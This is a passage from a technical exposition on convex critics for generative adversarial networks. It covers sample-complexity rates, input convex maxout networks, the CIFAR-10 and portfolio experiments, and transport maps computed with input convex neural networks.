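Like the Wasserstein distance, this distance wrongly ranks a copying generator first, a constant one second and a perfect one last. The copying generator scores zero and the perfect one at least 1.76. The constant generator, which always outputs the centre of the sphere, scores about 1 because |x| is the best critic and the opposite direction adds almost nothing.

A convex critic cannot do this on a line, where two samples from the same distribution interleave, because a convex function cannot score a real point higher than both of the generated points on either side of it. On a sphere, every sample point is a corner of the shape that the sample spans, so the critic can raise the score at each one separately. Gaussian data in high dimensions lie close to a sphere, so the same critic works almost as well on them. Photographs are far from uniform on a sphere, so the 0.88 result does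 not predict how the critic would perform on real images.

The convex critic is closely related to the nearest-neighbour critic of the Lipschitz class. For points on the unit sphere, ⟨x_i, x⟩ equals 1 − |x − x_i|²/2, so u is a set of bumps of height 0.88, one around each sample point, that reach zero at a distance of 1.33. The nearest point of the other sample is typically 1.36 away, just outside the bump. The nearest-neighbour critic can reach a score equal to this full distance, and the convex critic achieves about two thirds of that. Both critics must store every training point.

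### The n^(−2/d) rate

A 1-Lipschitz bump that reaches out to a distance r can be as high as r, while a bump added to a bowl-shaped function can only be about r²/2 high if the result is to stay convex. This makes little difference when the sample points are 1.36 apart, but when they are 0.1 apart, the heights are 0.1 and 0.005. Convex functions therefore lose much faster than 1-Lipschitz functions the ability to memorise the samples as these become denser.

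The metric entropy of the class reflects the same fact. Bronshtein proved in 1976 that convex functions with bounded values and bounded slope have entropy of order r^(−d/2) at resolution r, whereas the 1-Lipschitz functions have r^(−d). The exponent is halved because of curvature. If we approximate a smooth bowl by flat pieces of width h, the error is of order h² rather than h, so accuracy r requires about r^(−d/2) pieces of width √r. A convex function may also have sharp corners, but the slope bound limits how much it can turn at them in total. On a line, a convex function whose slope stays between −1 and 1 can turn by at most 2. A 1-Lipschitz zigzag critic with a hundred upward corners, each from slope −1 to slope +1, turns upwards by a total of 200.

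*Covering Numbers for Convex Functions* (2012) studied convex functions with bounded values but no bound on their slopes. The entropy of this class depends on the shape of the region. According to *Convex Regression in Multidimensions* (2020), it is still of order r^(−d/2) on a cube for average rather than worst-point error. On a ball, the entropy for mean squared error rises to r^(−(d−1)) when d is at least 3, almost as large as for Lipschitz functions. The slope bound in the VDC thus also keeps the class smaller.

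Dudley's integral turns the entropy into a rate. On the cube [−1, 1]^d we may assume that u(0) = 0, since adding a constant changes no gap, and then no critic exceeds B = C√d. If the entropy is at most K r^(−d/2), the Rademacher complexity for n points is at most

4s + (12√K/√n) × ∫ r^(−d/4) dr, with r running from s to B.

For d > 4, the integral is at most s^(1−d/4) / (d/4 − 1). Choosing s = n^(−2/d) makes s^(1−d/4) equal to n^(1/2−2/d), and dividing by √n gives n^(−2/d), so both terms are of order n^(−2/d).

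From this Domingo-Enrich and colleagues derived a guarantee for the VDC computed from n samples of each distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, it differs from the true VDC by at most

2√(18 C² d log(4/δ) / n) + 8K′ n^(−2/d),

where K′ depends on C and d. The paper prints log(δ/4), which is negative and has no real square root. The correct term is log(4/δ). Their theorems also leave out the condition that d is above 4, which the integral requires. In two dimensions, their bound on the CT distance between a distribution and its sample would shrink like 1/n. That is impossible, because the class contains linear functions and the error in a sample mean alone is of order 1/√n. Below four dimensions the convex class has the parametric rate, and at exactly four an additional logarithm appears.

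No better rate is possible for d above 4, up to logarithmic factors. The argument again uses the bowl b(x) = |x|²/2 and the plane that touches it at a sample point p. Raising this plane by ε and taking the maximum of the plane and the bowl gives a convex function that is higher than the bowl by ε at p and equal to it at distances beyond √(2ε) from p.

Among n random points in a cube, we can pick a fixed fraction that are all at least a constant multiple of n^(−1/d) apart. If we set √(2ε) equal to that spacing, ε is proportional to n^(−2/d) and each raised plane affects only one of the chosen points. Suppose each point gets a random sign, and we raise the planes at the chosen points with sign +1. Whatever the signs, the resulting critic is convex, and its scores are ε above the bowl at those points and equal to the bowl at the chosen points with sign −1. The class therefore correlates with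 random signs at order n^(−2/d).

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues used caps cut from a sphere in a similar way, and counted at least about 2^(n/16) clearly different critics. For the uniform distribution on the cube they obtained

E d_CT(μ, μ̂_n) ≥ c √( C / (d(1 + C) log n) ) × n^(−2/d),

with a constant c that does not depend on the dimension. Upper and lower bound thus agree in n except for the factor √(log n). They also observe that n^(−2/d) is the usual rate for the squared transport cost W₂², to which Toland duality connects the VDC.

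The 1-Lipschitz functions have the rate n^(−1/d), so convex critics in d dimensions need about as many samples as Lipschitz critics in d/2 dimensions. The table gives the sample size for an error of 0.1, again with all constants set to one.

| Dimension d | Convex critics | 1-Lipschitz critics |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| 20 | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ |
| 100 | 10⁵⁰ | 10¹⁰⁰ |

In ten dimensions, a rate of n^(−2/d) instead of n^(−1/d) makes the required dataset small enough to collect. But for d = 3,072, increasing n from 1 to 50,000 reduces n^(−2/d) only from 1 to 0.993, compared with 0.996 for n^(−1/d).

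### The size of the exact program

To find the best convex critic for N points, one does not have to search through functions. It is enough to choose a value u_i and a subgradient g_i at each point x_i. (A subgradient is the slope of a plane that touches the function at that point and lies nowhere above it.) The numbers come from some convex function exactly when

u_j ≥ u_i + ⟨g_i, x_j − x_i⟩ for every pair i ≠ j.

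Every convex function satisfies these inequalities, and given any numbers that satisfy them, the maximum of the N planes is a convex function with those values. The objective of the VDC, the average of u_i over one sample minus the average over the other, is linear in the unknowns. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues therefore describe the problem as a linear program, which is accurate if the slope bound consists of linear inequalities. The bound |g_i| ≤ C adds N quadratic constraints, but the problem stays convex.

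With 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images of 3,072 values each, N is 100,000. The program then has N(d + 1), or about 3 × 10⁸, variables and N(N − 1), or about 10¹⁰, inequalities. The exact 1-Lipschitz critic needs the same number of inequalities but only N variables, because the condition |u_i − u_j| ≤ |x_i − x_j| involves no subgradients. Checking all the convexity inequalities once takes about 3 × 10¹³ multiplications, which modern hardware can do in seconds, but a solver needs many such passes. Each generator step also moves half of the points, which changes the three quarters of the inequalities that involve a generated point, so the program has to be solved again.

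The program is small enough to solve on a batch of 128 real and 128 generated images, where it has under 800,000 variables and about 65,000 inequalities. But the sphere construction separates 128 points from 128 others even more easily than 50,000 from 50,000, so the critic would mostly depend on which images happened to be in the batch.

Another option is to improve a critic gradually by following the gradient of the objective, as GAN training normally does. A gradient step raises the value at every real point, lowers it at every generated point and leaves the subgradients unchanged, so it can violate the inequalities. Suppose a real point lies at 1 on a line, generated points lie at 0 and 2, and the critic starts at zero everywhere. One step might change the values at 0, 1 and 2 to −0.1, 0.1 and −0.1. No convex function has these values, because the middle one exceeds the average of the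 other two.

One way to return to the feasible set is to find the nearest values and subgradients that satisfy all the inequalities, but this is a quadratic program with the same 10¹⁰ constraints. A second way, which needs little computation, is to take the maximum of the N planes without adjusting them. This maximum is always convex. *Multivariate Convex Regression at Scale* (Chen and Mazumder, 2020) uses this repair to turn approximate solutions into valid ones. However, the repair can undo the progress of the step. In the example, the planes are flat at −0.1, 0.1 and −0.1, so their maximum is 0.1 everywhere and the gap between real and generated points returns to zero.

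### What current solvers manage

Statisticians have long studied the quadratic version of the program as convex regression, the task of fitting a convex function to noisy measurements. It has the same variables and inequalities but minimises the squared fitting error, so its solvers indicate what is feasible for a critic.

According to Chen and Mazumder, standard interior-point methods can handle up to a few hundred points, and several specialised methods up to about 3,000. *An augmented Lagrangian method with constraint generation for shape-constrained convex regression problems* (2020) reports that interior-point solvers quickly run out of memory because of the n(n − 1) inequalities, and that an earlier method took 17 minutes on 16 cores for 1,600 points in 80 dimensions.

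Chen and Mazumder got much further by leaving out most of the inequalities. They expected the number that matter at the optimum to be roughly proportional to the number of points. Their algorithm solves the problem approximately with a small subset of the inequalities, checks a random selection of the rest for violations, adds the most violated ones and repeats. On a single processor with 8 gigabytes of memory, it took between 1 and 18 minutes to come within 5% of the best known objective for 100,000 points in 20 dimensions. The time depended on how strongly they penalised steep slopes.

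That matches the number of points in the image example, but with 20 dimensions instead of 3,072. Even at one minute per solution, 50,000 generator steps would take five weeks. Penalising slopes, which made the problem easier, also improved predictions on new data, because an unpenalised fit overfits near the edge of the region the data span. In high dimensions, nearly all points are near that edge.

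In *Convex Regression at Scale*, Senapati and Blanchet (2026) asked how many inequalities one can drop without losing accuracy. For each point, they kept only the inequalities involving its K nearest neighbours. In tests with 1,500 points in 3 to 15 dimensions, 348 neighbours were enough to bring the prediction error within 7% of the full program's. Their experiments went up to 3,000 points and 20 dimensions. The commercial solvers Gurobi and MOSEK could not handle the full problem at the sizes Senapati and Blanchet wanted for comparison.

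Their guarantee is weaker than these results and weakens further as the dimension grows. For general convex functions in more than four dimensions, it requires K to be of order n^(2(d−1)/(2d−1)), up to logarithms. With 100,000 points and constants set to one, K is about 55,000 neighbours in 10 dimensions and 99,800 in 3,072 dimensions, which is nearly all the points.

Even with a perfect solver, the class of all convex functions would not be a good choice for regression. Senapati and Blanchet report that in dimension d above 5, the squared error of the least-squares fit over this class shrinks only like n^(−2/d) with n samples, while the best possible estimators achieve n^(−4/(d+4)). In ten dimensions, halving the error takes 32 times as much data with least squares and about 11 times as much with the best estimators. For critics, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues searched over convex neural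 networks with a fixed number of weights instead of the full class.

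## Input convex maxout networks

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues named their convex critics input convex maxout networks (ICMNs). Some of an ICMN's weights must be non-negative, which makes its output a convex function of its input. ICMNs can be trained with gradient methods, and the distance they define can be estimated at the parametric rate. But this distance is weaker than the original one, and in high dimensions no network of practical size can approximate every convex function well. In the only test on real images, ICMN critics improved the FID slightly.

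### Convexity layer by layer

ICMNs are a variant of input convex neural networks (ICNNs), which Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016) introduced in *Input Convex Neural Networks*. They wanted to make predictions by minimising a network's output over part of its input, for example to fill in the missing half of a photograph. This is much easier if the output is convex in that part. An ICNN that is convex in its whole input x computes its layers as

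z_{i+1} = g( W_i z_i + U_i x + b_i ),

where z_i holds the outputs of the previous layer (with z_0 = 0) and g is an activation function applied to each unit. The network is convex in x if no entry of any W_i is negative and g is convex and never decreases. The common activation ReLU, g(s) = max(0, s), meets this condition. The entries of U_i and b_i can have any sign.

The term U_i x connects the input directly to every layer. Ordinary networks do not need it, because a hidden unit can copy an input coordinate and a later layer can multiply the copy by any weight. In an ICNN that weight cannot be negative, so Amos and colleagues added the direct connections.

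In an ICMN, each unit takes the maximum of k linear functions instead. Let x^(1) = x. In layer ℓ, for ℓ from 2 to L, unit i computes

x_i^(ℓ) = (1/√m_ℓ) × max over j = 1, …, k of ( ⟨w_ij, x^(ℓ−1)⟩ + b_ij ),

where m_ℓ is the number of units in the layer. The output is f(x) = Σ a_i x_i^(L). The a_i and all weights on hidden units must be non-negative, while biases and weights on the input itself are free. A depth of L = 3 means two layers of maxima followed by a weighted sum.

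Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove convexity by induction.

1. Each unit in the first layer of maxima is a maximum of k affine functions of x, so it is convex.
2. Suppose every unit in one layer is convex in x. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and so is a maximum of k such sums. Every unit in the next layer is therefore convex.
3. The output is a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights, so it is convex too.

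The VDC also requires bounded slopes. In the theorems, each weight vector, taken together with its bias, has length at most one, and so does the vector a. Wherever no maximum is tied, f is locally linear, and its slope is the product of a and one matrix per layer. Each matrix has m_ℓ rows of length at most 1/√m_ℓ, so it cannot lengthen any vector, and the slope of f is at most one. These ICMNs therefore belong to the class of convex functions that defines the VDC with C = 1, so the surrogate VDC, which is the maximum over ICMNs only, never exceeds the VDC.

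### Two small networks built by hand

The function u(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁, x₂) exposed the failure of dominance in Pinelis's triangle example. An ICNN with two ReLU units can compute it:

z₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), z₂ = max(0, z₁ + x₂).

Since max(0, x₁ − x₂) + x₂ equals max(x₁, x₂), the output z₂ equals u. At the point (1, 0.5), for instance, z₁ is 0.5 and z₂ is 1. The only weight on a hidden unit is +1, and the second unit uses the direct connection to x₂. An ICMN needs only one unit with k = 3 to compute u, and its linear functions are 0, x₁ and x₂.

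In the triangle example, either network detects the gap of 1/6 between the averages under μ and ν. An ICNN with a single layer of ReLU units detects no gap, because its output is a linear function plus convex functions that each vary along one direction. The same is true of an ICMN with L = 2 and k = 2, since max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b). The surrogate VDC is zero for these networks, although ν does not dominate μ.

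A single negative weight on a hidden unit's output can make a maxout network non-convex. If one unit computes |x| as max(x, −x), a second unit that applies weight −1 and bias 1 to that output can compute max(0, 1 − |x|). This function peaks at zero and falls on both sides, which is the shape a critic needs to pick out one point from its neighbours.

The choice between ReLU and maxima matters when a critic has to be decreasing as well as convex. Gammer (2026), in *Universal neural network approximation of symmetric polyconvex energies and envelopes*, studied such networks as models of elastic materials. The obvious method is to allow only non-positive weights on the inputs. With ReLU units, every network F of this kind then satisfies

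F(0, 0) + F(1, 1) ≥ F(1, 0) + F(0, 1).

The convex decreasing function max(−2u − v, −u − 2v) violates this inequality, with −3 on the left and −2 on the right. The network therefore has an error of at least 1/4 somewhere on the unit square, however large it is. Gammer showed that using units that output the larger of two sums removes this limitation. ReLU networks are enough for critics that only have to be convex, because with enough units they can approximate every convex function on a cube.

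### Why a small network cannot memorise the sample

The convex critic that memorised a sample on the sphere used one affine piece for each sample point, so a single maximum of k pieces can single out only k points this way. In the example with two samples of 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions, 32 pieces would raise the average score on the first sample by 0.0006, compared with 0.88 for the full construction. A linear critic along the difference between the two sample means does better, but its gap is still only about 0.006.

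But in a network with several units, the number of pieces is not a reliable measure. Gammer proved that one layer of N ReLU units can produce as many affine pieces as the number of regions into which N hyperplanes can divide d-dimensional space, which is about N^d/d! for large N. For 32 units in ten dimensions, the exact formula gives about 108 million pieces, far more than 50,000 sample points.

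These pieces cannot be adjusted independently, because each is a sum of some of the same 32 affine functions. Changing any of the layer's 352 weights and biases moves millions of pieces. Singling out 50,000 unrelated images takes about 154 million numbers, but the image critic used by Domingo-Enrich and colleagues has about 5.9 million weights, judging by the layer sizes they list. The limit on memorisation therefore comes from the number of weights, as it does for networks without the convexity constraint.

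### Training by gradient steps and clipping

To estimate VDC(ν‖μ), the critic has to score samples from μ high and samples from ν low. One training step works as follows.

1. Draw a batch from each distribution and compute the gap in average score.
2. Change all weights slightly in the direction that increases the gap.
3. Set every negative weight on a hidden unit to zero.

For example, if a step lowers a hidden weight from 0.02 to −0.03, the third part resets it to 0. Resetting weights this way gives the nearest set of weights that satisfies the sign constraints, because each constraint involves only one weight. This projection takes one comparison per weight, whereas the one for the class of all convex functions was a quadratic program with about 10¹⁰ inequalities.

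The CT distance requires two critics, one for each direction. In both cases the generator then changes its samples to reduce the gap. When the aim is to make the generator dominate another distribution, it moves its samples to where the critic's score is higher. A convex function rises away from its minimum, so these moves tend to spread the samples out.

The method loses the guarantee that every local optimum is global, because the network's output is convex in the input but not in the weights. Amos and colleagues emphasise that training remains a non-convex problem. A surrogate VDC close to zero can therefore mean that one distribution dominates the other, that the network is too small to detect a failure of dominance, or that training did not find the best weights.

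The experiments also do not enforce the weight limits assumed in the theorems. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues propose penalising the size of the weights instead, but their algorithm for images penalises the squares of the critic's scores, which controls the slope only indirectly. Their algorithm for the CT distance lists no penalty.

### The parametric bound

For n samples from μ, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues bound the expected surrogate CT distance between μ and its empirical distribution by

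256 √( (L − 1) k m (m + 1) / n ) × ( √( (L + 1) log 2 + ½ log(L² + 1) ) + √π/2 ),

where m is at least as large as every layer width, including the input dimension. The data and the weight vectors all lie in unit balls. The proof applies the covering argument for parametric classes to the balls of weight vectors, which gives the rate 1/√n in any dimension.

As an example, take L = 3, m = 32 and k = 4.

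1. The product (L − 1)km(m + 1) is 2 × 4 × 32 × 33 = 8,448, and its square root is about 92.
2. The second bracket is about 2.87.
3. The bound is therefore 256 × 92 × 2.87 / √n, or about 67,000/√n.

For n = 50,000, the bound is about 300. According to the paper, such a critic's scores never exceed 3 in absolute value. Because its slope is at most one and the unit ball has diameter 2, each VDC is at most 2 and the CT distance is at most 4, so the bound gives no information until n passes about 280 million. Most of the bound's size comes from the numerical factors, since √(8448/50000) is only 0.41.

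The input dimension makes the bound much larger for images. The table keeps L = 3 and k = 4.

| Largest width m | Bound | Value at n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18,000/√n | 79 |
| 32 | 67,000/√n | 300 |
| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 image) | 6.4 million/√n | 28,500 |

The last row treats every layer as having 3,072 units. If only the input is that wide and the other layers have 32 units, counting the actual weights in the same proof gives about 460,000/√n, or 2,100 at n = 50,000. The proof also wrongly assumes that scores never exceed 1, which makes the bound slightly too low. Another proposition in the paper allows scores up to L, and for L = 3, correcting the error raises the constant by less than a factor of three.

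Halving the error bound for input convex maxout networks requires four times as much data in any dimension, whereas halving it for the class of all convex functions requires about 10¹⁵ times as much in 100 dimensions.

### How well networks approximate convex functions

The parametric rate applies to the surrogate distance, which can be much smaller than the CT distance over all convex functions. If every function in the full class is within distance *a* of some network, each VDC differs from its surrogate by at most 2*a*. The remaining question is how large the networks must be for *a* to be small.

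For a single maximum of k affine functions, Balázs, György and Szepesvári (2015) gave an answer in *Near-optimal max-affine estimators for convex regression*. Let D be the longest side of the region, and suppose that no component of the function's slope exceeds S. Then some maximum of k affine functions lies within

72 d S D k^(−2/d)

of the function everywhere. Their proof uses planes that touch the function f from below.

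1. The plane that touches f at a point p misses f(x) by at most (∇f(x) − ∇f(p)) · (x − p). The error is thus small if p is close to x both in position and in slope.
2. To control position and slope together, they consider the points x + t∇f(x) for a fixed t > 0. Because f is convex, two such points are at least as far apart as the original positions, and also at least t times as far apart as the slopes.
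3. They cover the set of these points with balls of radius √ε. This takes about ε^(−d/2) balls. Each x then has a touching point whose position differs by at most √ε and whose slope differs by at most √ε/t.
4. The error is at most the product of the two differences, ε/t. With k balls, ε is of order k^(−2/d).

The argument works even for functions with sharp corners. The exponent cannot improve, as the number of planes needed for the bowl |x|²/2 shows.

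If we drop the factor 72SD, an error of 0.1 in ten dimensions requires k = 10¹⁰ pieces. With the full constant on the cube [−1, 1]¹⁰ and S = 1, the bound guarantees this error only with about 6 × 10²⁰ pieces. For k = 4 and d = 3,072, the factor k^(−2/d) is 0.999, so the bound guarantees nothing useful. Functions that are Lipschitz but not convex are even harder to approximate. *Near-optimal Delta-convex Estimation of Lipschitz Functions* (2025) approximates them by combining maxima and minima of affine functions, and gives k^(−1/d) as the optimal rate.

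The slopes of a convex critic are also harder to approximate than its values, which matters for GANs because the generator learns from the critic's slope at the generated samples. Park and Kim (2026), in *Structure-Preserving Neural Approximation of Convex, Semiconvex, and Quasiconvex Functions*, proved that when a maximum of k affine functions approximates a smooth convex function, the best possible error shrinks only like k^(−1/d) if it includes the average error in the slope. They also showed that an ICNN with one unit per layer and k − 1 layers can compute any such maximum exactly with (d + 1)k parameters, so ICNNs achieve at least these approximation rates.

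Adding layers does not remove the dependence on dimension. Suppose ICMNs with P weights, limited in size as above, can approximate every function in the full class to accuracy r. Then a set of representatives for the networks at resolution r also represents the full class at resolution 2r. The entropy of the networks is about P log(1/r), times a factor for depth, and the entropy of the full class is of order r^(−d/2). Ignoring factors for depth and logarithms, P must therefore be at least of order r^(−d/2), however the layers are arranged.

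Domingo-Enrich and colleagues acknowledge that a small approximation error requires k to be exponential in d, and that n must then be much larger than k. Estimating the original CT distance through these networks can take more data than using the full class. With all constants set to one, the estimation error is √(k/n) and the approximation error is k^(−2/d). The two are equal when k = n^(d/(d+4)), which gives a total error of order n^(−2/(d+4)), compared with n^(−2/d) for the full class. In ten dimensions, an error of 0.1 would take 10⁷ samples with the networks and 10⁵ with the full class.

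The networks are useful for GANs only if the weaker distance still reflects the differences that matter. For example, if the data are spread uniformly over the unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions and the generator always outputs the centre, the VDC over all convex functions with slope at most one is 1. An ICMN whose first layer has 32 units with k = 4 depends on x only through its projection onto at most 128 directions. For a data point, this projection has a typical length of √(128/3072), or about 0.2, so with slopes of at most one the surrogate VDC cannot exceed about 0.2.

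### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues tested the surrogate VDC on CIFAR-10 images. They trained a baseline generator as a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty, which pushes the critic's slope towards one. They then trained a new generator with the same settings and two critics. An ordinary critic compared the new generator's output with real images, as before, and a convex critic compared it with the baseline generator's output. They added the resulting VDC, multiplied by 10, to the new generator's loss. They expected this to reduce mode collapse, because dominance implies extra spread.

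The convex critic had three convolutional layers, each followed by maxima over 16 values. Training ran for about 400 epochs with batches of 64 images. The runs with a convex critic were repeated for five random seeds, and the results were reported as the mean FID and one standard deviation.

| Training | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Baseline alone | 69.67 |
| Baseline loss plus VDC with an ICMN critic | 67.317 ± 0.776 |
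| Baseline loss plus VDC with an ICNN critic | 83.470 ± 3.732 |

The ICMN critic improved the FID by 2.4 points, about three times the standard deviation across its own runs. But the paper reports only one value for the baseline, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the baseline's random seed. The FID was computed on 2,500 images, 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set, which is a small sample for a score that compares the covariances of 2,048 features. The paper also cautions that its settings and FID software may differ from those used for other published scores.

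They attribute the improvement to larger support and less mode collapse. The FID cannot confirm this because it combines image quality and variety in one number, and they report no separate measure of variety.

With the ICNN critic, the FID was almost 14 points worse than the baseline, so adding a convex critic does not help in itself. The authors suggest that ICMNs did better because their basic units are maxima of affine functions, which the ICNN has to approximate. However, the ICNN, which Huang and colleagues designed for a different type of generative model, also kept its weights positive by passing them through a smooth positive function instead of clipping them. The experiment does not separate the effects of these two differences.

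It also does not test whether a restricted convex critic generalises better from scarce data, because the convex critic compares samples from two generators, and both can produce as many as training requires. Only the ordinary critic depends on the limited set of real images.

The baseline may also harm the result. Dominance in the convex order requires equal means, so the VDC penalises the new generator for any difference between its average image and the baseline's. If the baseline's average is wrong, the penalty discourages correcting it.

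### Mode collapse, portfolios and point clouds

A smaller experiment measured mode collapse directly, using a mixture of eight Gaussians in the plane as the target. During ordinary training, the generator covered only some of the Gaussians at a time and moved between them. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues took a collapsed generator from step 55,000 as the baseline and trained with the VDC penalty to improve on it.

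They assigned each generated point to its nearest Gaussian and computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting frequencies and equal shares. This score is 0 if the points are split equally among all eight Gaussians, 0.69 if they are split equally among only four and 2.08 if they all go to one. A generator could score 0 with points far from any Gaussian, so they also measured how likely the generated points were under the target mixture. Training with the penalty was more stable, and both measures improved as the weight on the VDC increased.

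This is the most direct evidence that the penalty can reduce mode collapse, but it comes from one simple two-dimensional target. The requirement of equal means could also have hindered the method. If the Gaussians lie on a circle of radius 1 and the baseline has collapsed onto one of them, a linear critic detects the difference in means. With slopes of up to one, even the true mixture therefore has a VDC of at least 1 relative to the baseline.

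The portfolio experiment used second-order stochastic dominance, a relation between uncertain returns. A return Y₂ dominates Y₁ if E(η − Y₂)₊ ≤ E(η − Y₁)₊ for every threshold η, meaning that Y₂'s expected shortfall below any threshold is no larger than Y₁'s. The corresponding critics are convex and decreasing. An ICMN gives such critics when its input weights are restricted to non-positive values. The ICMN in this experiment had two layers of eight units with k = 4.

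In the test problem, ξ is uniform on [0, 1] and the benchmark return is ξ rounded down to a multiple of 0.05. The portfolio returns zξ, and the task is to choose z between 1 and 2 to maximise the expected return, subject to dominating the benchmark. The known solution is z = 2, which gives an expected return of 1. The benchmark's expected return is 0.475, although the paper gives 0.5. The method reached z = 2 after 5,000 training steps.

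The test provides little evidence about the dominance penalty, because every allowed value of z satisfies the constraint. Since zξ is at least ξ, and ξ is at least its rounded-down value, every allowed portfolio does at least as well as the benchmark for every ξ. Maximising the expected return without any critic gives the same answer. With the paper's learning rate of 0.001, simple gradient updates would move z from 1 to 2 in about 2,000 steps.

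Domingo-Enrich and colleagues trained generators with the surrogate CT distance as the only loss. The targets were three sets of points in the plane: a spiral, a circle of eight Gaussians and the outline of the GitHub logo. The two critics had five layers of width 32, with maxima over two values and direct connections from the input to the hidden layers. They published plots in which the generated points come to resemble the targets closely, but gave no numerical score. These results show that gradient training with two convex critics can work, but they do not test the advantage in sample size, because in two dimensions the class of all convex functions also has the parametric rate.

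### Later work on stochastic dominance

Later researchers have developed practical methods for learning with stochastic dominance, mostly for outcomes that are single numbers, such as a financial return or a prediction error. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Expectations*, addressed the problem that dominance is only a partial order, so there may be no option that dominates all others. They defined

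Ω(X, Y) = max over η in [a, b] of ( F(X; η) − F(Y; η) ),

where, for second-order dominance, F(X; η) is the expected shortfall E(η − X)₊. If Ω is negative, X has a smaller expected shortfall than Y at every threshold in the interval.

Ω depends on the choice of [a, b]. For example, let X always be 1, and let Y be 0 or 2 with equal probability. On the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, Ω(X, Y) is −0.25, so X is better by a clear margin. On the interval from −1 to 3, Ω(X, Y) is 0, because both shortfalls are zero at thresholds below 0.

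A fixed benchmark, such as the baseline generator in the CIFAR-10 experiment, does not distinguish between two models that both dominate it. The method of Cen and colleagues instead uses the current model as the benchmark and looks for a model that dominates it by a margin ε. The new model then becomes the benchmark, and the search repeats until it finds no further improvement. Under mild technical conditions, this takes on the order of 1/ε² iterations. No other available model dominates the final one by more than ε on the interval. In tests on supervised learning, reinforcement learning and portfolios, the method performed about as well on average as standard training and gave better trade-offs against risk.

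A network's structure can also affect how fast it trains. *Stochastic Dominance Constrained Optimization with S-shaped Utilities* (2025) solves problems with second-order dominance and budget constraints. It divides the solution among two or three small networks, following the form of an approximate analytical solution. In one comparison, this design came close to convergence in about 300 steps, while a single standard network needed about 10,000.

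These methods do not extend directly to images, because a search over a single threshold η can check dominance only when each outcome is a single number.

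## Convex networks trained to compute transport maps

A surrogate VDC close to zero can mean that training failed to find a good critic. Optimal transport offers a way to test the training itself. The map that moves one distribution onto another with the smallest average squared distance is the gradient of a convex function, and researchers can build test cases where they know this function. In such tests, convex networks trained with gradient methods came close to the right map in up to 256 dimensions and on images of faces. But networks without the convexity constraint did about as well, and more accurate maps did not lead to better generated images.

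### Brenier's theorem

A transport map T from Q to P moves each point y to T(y) so that T(Y) has distribution P when Y has distribution Q. Usually many maps do this, and the optimal one has the lowest average squared distance |y − T(y)|². By Brenier's theorem, if Q has a density and both distributions have finite variance, there is exactly one optimal map, and it is the gradient of a convex function. *Optimal transport mapping via input convex neural networks* (Makkuva, Taghvaei and colleagues, 2020) starts from this theorem.

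On a line, the optimal map is the derivative of a convex function, which never decreases, so the map keeps points in order. For example, if mass at 0 and 1 has to move to 2 and 3, the squared distances add up to 4 + 4 = 8 if the points stay in order and 9 + 1 = 10 if they cross. In higher dimensions, the requirement that the map keep points in order becomes the requirement that it be the gradient of a convex function. The optimal map from a Gaussian with mean 0 to one with mean μ, both with identity covariance, sends y to y + μ, which is the gradient of |y|²/2 + ⟨μ, y⟩.

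Conversely, the gradient of any differentiable convex function is the optimal map from Q to whatever distribution it turns Q into. Choosing the convex function first therefore gives a transport problem with a known answer.

### A min-max problem over two convex networks

Makkuva and colleagues began with the dual form of the transport problem, in which half the least average squared distance equals the largest value of E_P a(X) + E_Q b(Y) over all pairs of functions a and b with a(x) + b(y) ≤ ½|x − y|². This constraint is hard to enforce because it applies to every pair of points, so they removed it in three steps.

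1. Write f(x) = ½|x|² − a(x) and g(y) = ½|y|² − b(y). The constraint becomes f(x) + g(y) ≥ ⟨x, y⟩, and the task is now to minimise E_P f(X) + E_Q g(Y).
2. For a given f, the smallest g that satisfies the constraint is the conjugate f\*(y), the maximum over x of ⟨x, y⟩ − f(x). At the optimum f is convex, and the gradient of f\* is the optimal map from Q to P.
3. Computing f\* takes a separate maximisation for each y. Instead, a second convex function g proposes the point x = ∇g(y). No proposal gives more than f\*(y), and g = f\* gives exactly that.

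The result is a game in which f maximises and g minimises

E_Q[ f(∇g(Y)) − ⟨Y, ∇g(Y)⟩ ] − E_P f(X).

This closely resembles a GAN. The map ∇g is the generator, and f is a convex critic that scores generated samples above real ones. The terms containing f are the same gap as in the VDC, but without a bound on the slope. The remaining term favours maps whose outputs align with their inputs, and so selects the optimal transport map.

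Makkuva and colleagues used an ICNN for each function. In each round they updated g between 10 and 25 times and f once, and then set f's negative hidden weights to zero. For g they only added a penalty on negative hidden weights. They constrained f more strictly because a non-convex f can make the game unbounded. For example, if f(x) = −|x|², training g can lower the objective without limit by moving g's outputs ever further away. If f is convex, the best g is f\*, which is also convex. Relaxing the constraint on g therefore leaves the solution unchanged, and in their experiments it sped up convergence.

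They also bounded the error of the map. Suppose f − α|x|²/2 is still convex for some α > 0, g is within ε₁ of the best response to f, and f is within ε₂ of the best first move. Then the average squared error of ∇g is at most

4(ε₁ + ε₂)/α.

(The paper prints 2 instead of 4, but combining the two halves of its proof gives 4.) By this bound, a nearly solved game yields a nearly correct map. The bound does not establish whether gradient steps will nearly solve the game, and it is useless for a piecewise linear f because no positive α works.

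In two dimensions, the learned maps split the source cleanly and sent each part to the nearest piece of a checkerboard or of a mixture of eight Gaussians. They can do this because each map is the gradient of a convex network, which can jump, as the gradient of |x| jumps from −1 to +1 at zero. A standard generator is continuous, so it left trails of points between the pieces.

The main numerical test used Gaussians in 784 dimensions whose means differed by 1, 5 or 10 in every coordinate. The squared error in the mean of the moved samples was between 0.02% and 0.07% of the squared distance between the two means. This is a weak test, since a map that sends every point to the target mean would have zero error. For handwritten digits, the method took 16 features from another network as input, rather than pixels. Makkuva and colleagues describe these experiments as a proof of concept.

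### A benchmark with known maps

*Do Neural Optimal Transport Solvers Work?* (Korotin, Genevay and colleagues, 2021) used the converse of Brenier's theorem to build a stricter test. Starting from a random mixture of three Gaussians, they trained two ICNNs whose gradients approximately mapped it, each to a different mixture of ten Gaussians. The average of the two networks is also convex, so its gradient defined both the target distribution and the correct map, in dimensions from 2 to 256.

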